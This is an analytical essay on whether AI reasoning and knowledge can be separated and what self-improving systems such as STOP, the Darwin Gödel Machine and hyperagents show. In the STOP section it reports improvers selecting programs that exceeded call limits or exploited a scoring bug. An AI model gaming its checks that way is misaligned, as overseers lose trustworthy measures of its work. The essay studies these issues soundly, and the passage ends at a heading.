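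In discussing the foom, Yudkowsky listed several paths that AI might take. In one, programmers with only partial insight build a mind that does many tasks well but can't redesign itself, and they improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. This path describes well how language models developed up to about 2025. He expected the real break from smooth progress to come later, when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. Models have only recently begun to do much of that work.

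## Whether reasoning and knowledge can be separated

Hanson's "content" covered most of what Yudkowsky called "insight", so they may partly have been arguing about the same thing by different names. One way to check is to look for cases where there is plenty of knowledge but little reasoning, or the reverse.

### Three test cases

An encyclopedia with a search function seems to have knowledge without reasoning. A search for the melting point of lead returns 327 °C. A search for whether lead can be cast in a tin mould may return nothing, even though the article on tin gives its melting point as 232 °C, because answering requires comparing the two numbers. A programmer could add a feature that compares melting points, then one that chains several comparisons, then one that chooses which facts to compare. With enough of these features the encyclopedia would be reasoning, but it's hard to say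 which feature would turn lookup into reasoning.

The opposite case would be a brilliant logician of 1850 who is given EURISKO's source code but has never seen a computer. The logician could make nothing of the code at first, but with an Interlisp manual could work out where EQ can safely replace EQUAL, which EURISKO never managed. The logician would still miss the bug in EQUAL without running any code, as a Gödel machine would. This isn't pure reasoning either, because the logician already knows arithmetic and grammar and has the habit of checking special cases.

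The hardest case is a skilled programmer who looks at a page of code, says it will crash, and can't explain how they knew. The ability came from years of practice with code, so it looks like domain knowledge, but an interviewer could get hardly any facts or rules out of the programmer. A better test would be to give the programmer a program in an unfamiliar language, and then perhaps a legal contract. If they still spot the mistakes, some of the ability is general. This test measures how far an ability carries over to new subjects, without requiring anyone to decide whether it is reasoning or knowledge.

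### If methods are knowledge too

Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that control strategies are also knowledge suggests that reasoning and knowledge are not really separate. Someone can learn, store and use both "Look for a counterexample before you attempt a proof" and "NCONC alters one of the lists it joins". The advice about counterexamples is more general, since it helps in mathematics, law and programming, while the fact about NCONC helps only in Lisp. On this view, asking whether a system needs reasoning or knowledge amounts to asking how much of the knowledge it needs is general.

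Allen Newell, who later helped create Soar, developed a more careful version of this idea in *The Knowledge Level* (1980). He defined knowledge by what it lets an observer predict. If you say "he'll fix it, he knows about cars", you predict what someone will do from his goals and what he knows, without any theory of how his brain works. Newell called this a description at the knowledge level. The data structures and procedures that produce the behaviour belong to a lower level, the symbol level.

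At the knowledge level, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so anyone who knows the rules of chess knows how to play perfectly. Newell accepted this consequence and said that the description was only an approximation, and often a poor one. Real systems need time to get at what they know, which he put in a slogan:

representation = knowledge + access

One of his examples shows how much access can matter. The task is to cover a chessboard that is missing two opposite corners, which leaves 62 squares, with 31 dominoes. Trying out layouts takes a very long time, but the colours of the squares show that the task is impossible. Each domino covers one black square and one white one, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

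Suppose a programmer teaches this trick to a program that used to try every layout. The old program would eventually have reached the same answer, so an observer willing to wait could say that it already had the knowledge and that the programmer only improved its access to it. An observer who gives the program one second would say that the programmer supplied the knowledge. Newell wrote that if rearranging a program's processing gives it a new ability, the programmer has probably added some knowledge. So the same ability can count as better reasoning or as more knowledge, depending on how long the observer waits.

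The Gödel machine is an extreme case because, at the knowledge level, it starts out knowing every rewrite that its axioms imply, and its search for proofs only gives it access to that knowledge. This description leaves out nearly everything that matters for a practical machine.

Newell still considered the distinction useful. He thought Mycin's main contribution was medical knowledge, because its method of inference was already well understood. In contrast, Hans Berliner greatly improved a backgammon program by changing how it combined its evaluations of a position, without adding to anyone's understanding of backgammon. Researchers can therefore work on knowledge and processing separately, even though many abilities can be described in terms of either.

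A reasoner also can't consist entirely of stored knowledge. Lewis Carroll illustrated this in 1895 with a tortoise who accepts that A is true and that A implies B, but won't accept B until someone writes down the rule that lets him infer it. He then asks for another rule that lets him apply that one, and so on forever. A system therefore needs some machinery that applies rules. Carroll's argument doesn't show that it needs much, and a few lines of code might be enough.

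### Learning, competence and Chollet's measure

Other writers think there is a real distinction but draw it in a different place. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, separates learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, we would still recognise the scientist's intelligence. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but software developers routinely separate them, because each released version of an AI system can be fixed, performing well without learning anything.

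Drexler adds that the ability to learn is itself a capability. A program that develops new capabilities can put them in some other program and leave itself unchanged. If so, skill at improving AI systems is one more competence, and it presumably depends on specific knowledge as others do.

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, wanted to measure the learning side. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had. For each task, the formula is roughly:

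intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of a good solution that the system contained at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising, so repetition and noise don't count. Generalisation difficulty is how much of a good solution is still missing when you combine the starting system with the simplest program that handles all the practice cases. All three are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Chollet then averages the result over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to valuable ones.

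Here is a comparison with invented numbers, in which two systems end up equally good at a programming task:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill reached | 90 | 90 |
| Priors | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Intelligence on this task | 90 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 10 | 90 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 90 |

System B scores nine times as high because it started with little and had to handle much more that its practice hadn't covered. A system that could already do the task would score close to zero however well it performed, so the encyclopedia would score very low.

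But System A needs less new information to reach the same skill. If both had to improve their own code, A might well start sooner, and B's advantage would show up later, when the work reached subjects new to both. The formula also leaves out computing power and time, though Chollet says it could include them.

It doesn't separate methods from facts either. Chollet counts the whole initial system, including its learning procedure, when he works out its priors, so a procedure that happens to suit the task raises the priors just as stored facts would. His distinction between what a system starts with and how well it uses that is useful, but it isn't the one Lenat and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

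The formula also cannot be applied exactly, because no program can compute the length of the shortest program for every task. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) has never heard of anyone measuring generalisation, and expects maximising it would lead to something trivial.

Chollet's practical substitute is ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require very little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as number and simple geometry. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that AI models have nearly saturated the first version, and asks whether a model that has found a rule can also use it in closely related tasks. A high score doesn't settle how intelligent these models are by Chollet's definition, because they have had an enormous amount of training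 before the test.

### Learners without assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner needs some priors, although Chollet's formula might suggest that the ideal learner would have none. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learners do equally well on cases they haven't seen if you average over every possible rule that could govern the world. He and William Macready published a similar result for search methods the following year.

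A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose three yes-or-no features determine whether a change to a program is safe, which gives eight combinations. A learner sees the right answers for six and has to predict the other two. Those two have four possible pairs of answers, all consistent with what the learner has seen. Whatever it predicts, it gets both right for one pair, one right for two pairs, and none right for the last, so it averages one out of two over the four pairs, the same as tossing a coin. This average is the same whether the learner looks carefully for patterns or always predicts the opposite of the pattern.

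So a learner needs some assumption about which rules are more likely than others, which is the inductive bias that Hall discussed.

But the theorems don't settle how specific the assumption has to be. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million combinations, and therefore about 2 to the power of a million possible rules. Programs of up to 1,000 bits can express fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them, a tiny share, so nearly all the rules in Wolpert's average look like long lists of coin tosses. Seeing part of such a list doesn't help a learner predict the rest. If the world mostly follows rules with short descriptions, a learner can do far better than chance by preferring simple rules, and that preference is as useful in chemistry as in programming. So the theorems are compatible with a small general core, as long as it includes a suitable preference. They don't show whether such a core would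 learn quickly enough to be useful, which Lenat doubted.

### Finding and removing facts in language models

Language models store facts and methods together in the same billions of numbers, called weights. Several groups have recently tried to pull them apart.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the division inside the weights. Some small changes to the weights make a model's predictions worse on a great many texts, which suggests that they affect machinery those texts share. Others matter for one memorised passage and hardly show up when you average over many texts. Merullo and colleagues took a model with seven billion weights and removed from three of its layers the components that mattered little on average. They then measured how much of its original performance remained:

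| Kind of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

This is good evidence that logical reasoning and recitation rely on largely different parts of the weights. But tasks fall on a continuum between the two, and arithmetic, which most people would call reasoning, is near the recitation end. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had memorised its sums, like the calculators in Yudkowsky's parable, or calculated them with narrow machinery that the edit damaged. The edit also affected some kinds of facts more than others. The model kept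 most of what it knew about countries' largest cities, but its score on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's internal activity separates reasoning questions from factual ones. This is weaker evidence, because a model could distinguish the two kinds of question and still use much the same mechanisms to answer both.

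### Looking facts up

A more drastic approach is to stop a model from storing facts. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a design that moves facts about people, places and so on into an external database during training. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, made this design more flexible. They marked the facts in the training text and trained the model to signal when it needed a fact, rather than to predict the marked words. The software then uses the model's internal state at that moment to search an index of about 240 million Wikipedia snippets, and inserts the best match into the text.

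With 360 million weights, the model scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, a test of difficult factual questions, while an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text scored 1.3. When Feldman and colleagues switched off the lookup, the score fell to 0.5, so the facts were stored outside the model. Its scores on tests of language understanding stayed close to the ordinary model's. A system can evidently handle language without storing many facts, but a model this small can't do much hard reasoning, so the result is weaker evidence on whether advanced reasoning would also work with few stored facts.

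Looking up facts also takes some skill. Feldman and colleagues found that forcing the model to look something up before it answered raised its scores by up to 9.3 points, because it often failed to do so when it needed to. On one set of questions about obscure subjects, most of its errors came from retrieving the wrong fact, and it rarely misused a correct one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a similar mixture in a much larger system. A smaller model with search easily beat a larger one without it on short factual questions, yet the developers still train their models on a broad range of facts, partly because domain knowledge helps a model write good search queries.

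### Training to reason on a few facts

*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several universities, describes models that learned from a deliberately small set of facts. The researchers used other language models to turn about 58,000 articles, mostly from Wikipedia, into questions and answers with worked reasoning. They trained a model with 600 million weights on the result, then trained it again on the same questions and answers without the reasoning.

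The two versions differed by only half a point in recalling facts. But without the worked reasoning, scores fell by ten points on a test about nuclear energy and by nine on a test of resisting popular misconceptions. Practice at reasoning therefore improved some results that the facts alone didn't, though removing it lowered the average over all the open-ended tests only from 24.3% to 22.0%.

This skill did not make up for missing facts. The models did noticeably worse than competing models on tests that reward broad knowledge. The researchers also asked their largest model about 600 subjects that weren't in its training articles. It declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects that were. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable claims were correct, compared with 82% for subjects in the articles.

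Extra training on material about telecommunications did raise the 600-million-weight model's score on a test of that subject, from 41.6% to 56.7%. The material included exercises as well as facts, so added knowledge doesn't account for all of the gain.

### Does reasoning carry over?

The most direct test of whether reasoning and knowledge can be separated is *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025). They built two versions of a small world with 161,000 facts. One used real names, and the other replaced them consistently, so that Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and Toronto became Metrovale. Each question appeared in both versions and needed exactly the same reasoning, but in the renamed version, what a model remembered about real people and places didn't help. A typical question asks who gave their name to the city where a certain actor was born.

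When six models answered from memory, they scored about 20 out of 100 on the real names and almost nothing on the invented ones. When they received the right documents, mixed with irrelevant ones, they did as well with the invented names as with the real ones, and sometimes better. Gu and colleagues think the models were less likely to be distracted by what they remembered. (*MemoReason* (2026) sets out to test a stronger suspicion, that models sometimes skip the reasoning and recall an answer they have memorised.)

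So the models' reasoning carried over to unfamiliar people and places once they had the facts. But renaming removes only facts about particular things. The models still knew that hospitals employ doctors and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, so they weren't in the position of the logician looking at Lisp.

A model can be good at one kind of reasoning and poor at another, even when it is given all the facts it needs. *Composition Collapse* (2026) describes a test in which a model with seven billion weights was given the necessary facts about invented people and places. It answered 94–97% of questions correctly when it had to chain together spatial relations, 73–79% when it had to chain family relations, and none when it had to add up a chain of numerical differences. The zero may be due to the format of the questions, since models of that size can usually add small numbers. But the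 gap between the scores for family and spatial relations is wide enough to show that reasoning skill isn't a single quantity, even in one model.

Gu and colleagues also had models explore the small world, starting on one page and following links to reach another in no more than 30 steps. When the models could see only the links, they succeeded 20 to 30 percentage points more often with real names than with invented ones. Letting them read the pages as well narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini, one of the OpenAI models tested. Real names let the models use prior knowledge, which invented names prevented. For example, a model looking for the Brussels metropolitan area chose the link to Ghent because it recalled that Ghent is in Belgium, which none of the pages it had visited mentioned.

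A program working on its own source code would face much the same problem. It can read every line, so in principle it has all the facts about what the code does. But a large program has too many lines for the system to examine every possible change, so it has to guess which file to open next. It will guess better if it already knows how programs like itself are usually organised. Reasoning can replace that knowledge, but only as fast as the system can read the code.

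## What language models that improve AI systems show

Lenat had to type in descriptions of 200 Lisp functions before EURISKO could experiment with code, and its edits to ordinary Lisp still usually broke something. A language model, by contrast, starts with broad factual knowledge and strong programming expertise, because its training text includes many programs, manuals and discussions of bugs, along with textbooks on search methods and published research on AI. That text also covers language models in general, but it doesn't give the model reliable knowledge of the particular system it is running in.

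An AI can use this knowledge to improve AI systems in several ways. The one that takes the least computing is rewriting a scaffold, the ordinary program that gives a language model tools, memory and a procedure to follow. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model's knowledge and reasoning ability stay fixed. Retraining a model changes the weights and can change both. AI research also includes deciding which problems are worth working on and whether a result means anything. The best-documented experiments with systems that edit themselves involve scaffolds, because training a large model dozens of times takes too much computing.

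### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, gave an early demonstration with OpenAI's GPT-4. They started with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks the language model for several better versions, scores them and returns the best. Because the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code:

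new improver = old improver(score for improvers, old improver, language model)

STOP scores an improver by running it on an ordinary programming task and measuring how good the resulting programs are. The main task is to predict labels for strings of ten binary digits. Each label depends on whether a hidden selection of the digits contains an odd or even number of ones, and some of the labels in the training examples are wrong.

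With GPT-4, average performance on new examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. While editing the improver, GPT-4 was given only the improver's code and a general description of the scoring, not this task. Zelikman and colleagues then tested an improver produced by four rounds on five other tasks, without further changes. It beat the original improver on all five, by widely varying amounts. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying many logical conditions at once, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem.

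GPT-4's proposals for better improvers included beam search (keeping several of the best versions and developing each), genetic algorithms, and simulated annealing, which accepts some worse versions early on to avoid getting stuck. These textbook methods are much older than GPT-4, but it still had to adapt them to a program that calls a language model. Researchers published a similar use of beam search only after GPT-4's training data cutoff. GPT-4 seems to have used both starting knowledge and general reasoning, and the experiment can't separate the two.

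The results were much worse when a weaker model, GPT-3.5, ran the same loop. Average performance fell, and only three of 25 runs gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 often proposed sensible ideas, but its code for them was too simple or wrong. It sometimes chose methods, such as replacing random strings in a few lines, that did little harm to a short solution but broke the longer improver. Other runs got stuck with an improver that returned every program unchanged.

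With the same seed and procedure, GPT-4 improved its scaffold and GPT-3.5 damaged it, which fits Hall's idea of a threshold of ability. GPT-3.5 could name suitable methods, so it seems to have lacked programming skill more than knowledge of what to try. But GPT-4 also knew more and reasoned better, so comparing the two models can't show which difference mattered.

With the original improver, GPT-3.5 scored 65% and GPT-4 scored 61%. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4 writing more ambitious programs, which tended to run out of time. A model's score on the task was therefore a poor predictor of how well it could improve the improver.

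STOP also had problems similar to EURISKO's with H59. When the experimenters didn't strictly enforce limits on calls to the model, programs that exceeded the limits scored higher, so the improver selected them. Another program returned its answers in an unexpected format, and the scoring code calculated its accuracy as over 1,000%.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad change can spoil everything that follows. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, the DGM, that keeps an archive of versions and can return to any of them. Unlike the original Gödel machine, it relies on tests rather than proofs.

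The DGM starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views or replaces whole files. The system then repeats this cycle 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
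3. The parent implements the proposal in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents learned to view and edit parts of a file, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have another model choose the best attempt. These features would not surprise an experienced programmer, but the DGM added them without specific instructions to do so.

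Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a sample of 50 tasks, on which the full system scored 38.0%, higher than its score on the whole benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
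| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third version, improved agents never make any of the improvements themselves. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so nearly two-thirds of the gain didn't require recursion. Removing the archive reduced the gain far more than removing self-editing did. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full Polyglot run three times with similar results, but a single SWE-bench run takes about two weeks, and differences between single runs may be partly due to chance.

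Zhang and colleagues also put other language models into the finished scaffolds, without further self-editing:

| Benchmark and model | Original scaffold | DGM's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. That's a fair reading of the SWE-bench results, but on Polyglot the new scaffold raised either model's score by only about one point. The DGM had developed that scaffold with o3-mini, so many of its changes may have compensated for o3-mini's particular weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0% in the original scaffold, so replacing o3-mini with it raised the score more than 80 rounds of self-editing did.

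The scaffolds carried over to new tasks. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The DGM's improvements are therefore fairly general within programming. But the language model's weights never change, so these experiments provide little evidence about how a system could improve its underlying knowledge or reasoning.

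### Whether the edits respond to the failures

The DGM appears to look at its mistakes, work out what is wrong with itself and fix it, which would mean it uses a self-model. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) uses the public logs to test this. When the DGM bases an edit on a failed task, it chooses the task at random from those the parent agent failed. If the edit responds to that failure, the new agent should solve that task more often than the other tasks the parent failed.

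Of the 145 edits that He could use, 12 repaired the failure they started from, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The new agents solved 8.3% of the chosen tasks and 11.6% of the others. The difference is small enough to be noise, but He calculates that the test would probably have detected a real advantage of eight percentage points or more for the chosen tasks.

The edits may still have been useful. A better editing tool might help with every task equally, and He's measure would then find no connection with the chosen task. The DGM also asks o1 for general improvements. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the editor change a range of lines.

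However, the average edit didn't help much either. A typical edit in that run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. He simulated the process with edits whose true average effect was zero, keeping the DGM's rules for choosing parents. The best simulated agent typically reached 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. He took the simulation's settings from the same runs, so this shows only that testing and selection could have produced the rise by themselves, not that they did.

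The one clear effect of self-editing was that more of the new agents worked. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent made every edit. The original agent's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of its run to 23% in the second, while the self-editing agents' rate rose from 43% to 55%. Perhaps agents with better tools could cope with increasingly complicated code and the original agent couldn't.

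This is a form of recursive self-improvement, because earlier changes made later ones more likely to work. But it can't go very far. The share of working agents started at 43%, so it can grow by a factor of about 2.3 at most, and He found no sign that better agents made better edits.

These results also suggest that programming expertise helps by supplying working agents to test and select from. Unlike EURISKO, a language model can make substantial changes to an agent, and about half of the changed agents still run. This requires knowing how to program, but not necessarily understanding why a particular agent fails.

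He also studied self-revision in much smaller models, and here feedback sometimes did guide the changes. In one experiment, a model with four billion weights revised its own instructions. When it was given one of its failures with the correct answer, the revised instructions fixed that question 52% of the time and other failures only 27% of the time. But the average revision also lowered the model's overall score by 19 points. Often the model had rewritten a line about keeping answers short and in a fixed format, then lost marks because its answers were too long or in the wrong format. In a second study, He prevented the model from editing such instructions, and most of the damage disappeared.

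The model was especially bad at diagnosing one fault that He planted, a rule to write counts in words. The rule made it answer "five" where the marking scheme required "5". In 12 revisions based on such failures, the model's diagnosis mentioned the rule seven times. Six of those mentions said that the model had failed to follow the rule, when it had followed it exactly. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly. The model was given its own instructions, its answer and the correct answer, and could tell that "five" means 5, but it lacked an accurate account of what its instructions were making it do. A stronger model might well have recognized this, so the experiment doesn't show that language models in general can't diagnose their own faults.

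Some of the DGM's successors try to address these weaknesses. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) aims to improve the diagnosis behind each edit without running more tests, and describes itself as comparative evolution. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), each self-edit begins with a stated limitation of the agent and a mechanism that might remove it, and the agent must make exactly one focused change. Both would be good candidates for He's test, which could show whether the edits repair the weaknesses they target.

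The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the system picks parents, judging each agent by the performance of all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's developers chose this measure because they found that an agent's benchmark score doesn't match its potential for self-improvement. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to the original Gödel machine, which also valued a change by its later consequences. But descendants' scores also depend on luck and later edits, so they only indirectly measure how well an agent understands itself.

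### Self-improvement outside programming

The DGM depends on an overlap between its task and self-improvement, since an agent that programs better should also be better at modifying programs, including its own. The approach would suit an agent that writes poetry much less well, because skill at poetry doesn't help with editing Python. The DGM also can't change the procedure that proposes its improvements. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) therefore distinguishes systems that modify themselves under a fixed procedure from systems that also improve the procedure.

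Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, built a system of the second kind from the DGM. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. Both are parts of the same program, so the meta agent can rewrite itself. The researchers tried it on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and on designing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median results of five runs, on tasks the system hadn't seen:

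| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM customised by hand for these subjects | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagent without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zero scores for paper review exaggerate the gain. There are only two possible answers, so guessing should score well above zero. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and much of the early progress came from fixing this. The full system's small lead over the hand-customised DGM could also be due to chance. Still, the full system reached that level without anyone rewriting its improvement procedure for each subject, which the original DGM clearly needed.

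A further experiment separated skill at a task from skill at improvement more directly. The researchers gave hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics a new subject, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much the task agent improved. The gain was 0.630 with both the meta agent and the task agent from the earlier runs, 0.620 with only the meta agent from those runs, 0.100 with only the task agent, and zero with neither. The 0.100 figure varied widely between runs. Agents from the hand-customised DGM also gained nothing in the new subject.

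So the hyperagents had learned something about improving programs that also helped in other subjects. They had written code to track scores across versions and a memory for lessons from earlier changes. In one note, a hyperagent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that a later version should combine their strengths. McCarthy had asked Lenat and Feigenbaum what a knowledge base about learning would contain. Habits like these are at least part of an answer, and they are knowledge in the broad sense even though they aren't about any particular subject.

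The notes are also a modest self-model. Like Yudkowsky's imaginary Aisa, the system records how it behaves and uses that record to choose its next change. But the notes describe the results of changes more than how the code works. The experiment also doesn't show whether the gain came from the memory, the score tracking or some other edit.

The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 rounds in which the meta agent could keep changing, hyperagents that started with earlier experience scored 0.640 on grading and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Earlier experience gave the system a faster start, but there's little sign that it raised the system's eventual limit. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model, the tests and the way of picking parents all stayed fixed in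 the main experiments.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

Training a small model takes little compute, so AI agents can try many methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, going along with users' mistaken beliefs, and exploiting flaws in a goal. The agents couldn't use a stronger model to generate training data, so they had to find a method that worked without one.

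In each project, other agents first surveyed the published research. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the small model for about half an hour and submitted it to a separate evaluator, then read the shared results before trying again. The evaluator scored each method by the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that it closed. The score was a geometric mean over several benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero, however well it did on the others. The evaluator also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

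The agents found methods that worked for all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the gains carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the ten kinds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

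The contest was unequal. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop their ideas, but they couldn't see how those ideas performed and revise them. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 methods, so it probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues point this out and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

Thirty runs that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents may have already learned from the literature whatever the researchers had to offer, or the first idea may hardly matter after enough rounds of testing. All the runs began with the same survey of published work, so the comparison doesn't show how well the agents would do without human knowledge.

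People still decided what counted as success. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise. Researchers prevented this by choosing several benchmarks. In a separate project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. These agents also outperformed human researchers, again on a problem with a clear measure of success.

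Neither project is strictly self-improvement, since the agents trained other models and didn't change themselves. To improve a model with two billion weights, an agent needs some understanding of how such models learn, but it doesn't need a self-model.

### Research inside an AI company

When a company uses its current model to help build the next one, the AI is improving itself, at least in a loose sense. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this is well under way at Anthropic, though the 80% figure comes from the company itself and covers only coding.

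METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) objected that a staff survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little information about the risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It added that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

METR also tracks progress by the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete alone, measured by how long they take a person. According to The Next Web, that length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

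The faster pace is consistent with better AI systems speeding up further improvements, but more spending on computing could have the same effect. The trend doesn't show that AI could keep the process going without people. It also doesn't separate the effects of knowledge and reasoning, since newer models usually have more of both, as well as better scaffolds.

Thomas Kwa argues in an analysis of Anthropic's figures that a big rise in the amount of code is weaker evidence, because work other than coding can hold research up. Suppose a project spends half its time on coding and the other half on choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, unless AI also helped with the other half.

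There is some evidence that language models are starting to develop research judgement. The Next Web describes an internal Anthropic experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's figure rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article describes this both as picking a better step than the researcher and as matching the researcher's judgement, which are different things. Choosing the next step in a project already under way is also easier than deciding which project to start.

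### Judging which research is worth doing

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), researchers at Anthropic, tested that harder kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and then revise their scores. From the researchers' strongly held opinions, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that another human researcher would prefer the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time.

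The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. It got about 55 of 92 answers right, just under two standard deviations above the 46 expected by chance. Almost all the other models were also within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the strongest models at general agentic work.

With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so these results don't reliably rank the models. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. That would be a fairly specific fault, and it might be possible to correct.

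The researchers' preferences don't prove which proposal was better, because nobody carried out all the proposals to see which produced useful results. A model could disagree with the researchers and be right, though agreement near 50% is no particular reason to think so. The researchers could also discuss each proposal before settling on a score, while in the standard test a model just saw both proposals and gave a probability.

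These poor results don't necessarily conflict with the success of the automated alignment researchers. Suppose that only 2% of an agent's ideas are any good, and that it can't tell which. If it can test 150 ideas quickly and reliably, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one good one. If each test takes months and it has time for only three, its chance is about 6%. Testing therefore makes up for poor judgement only when the agent can run many tests. The DGM's archive may work in much the same way, by testing many edits whose value nobody could predict.

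It is less clear what the models lack when they judge proposals. They may lack domain knowledge, since experienced researchers have seen projects fail for reasons that nobody published. They may have the relevant facts but reason badly about what an experiment would reveal. Or they may weigh novelty, importance and difficulty differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues' scores fit all of these explanations. Researchers could distinguish between them by giving a model detailed records of past projects, including the failures, and seeing whether its choices improve.

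## What follows for the design of self-modifying systems

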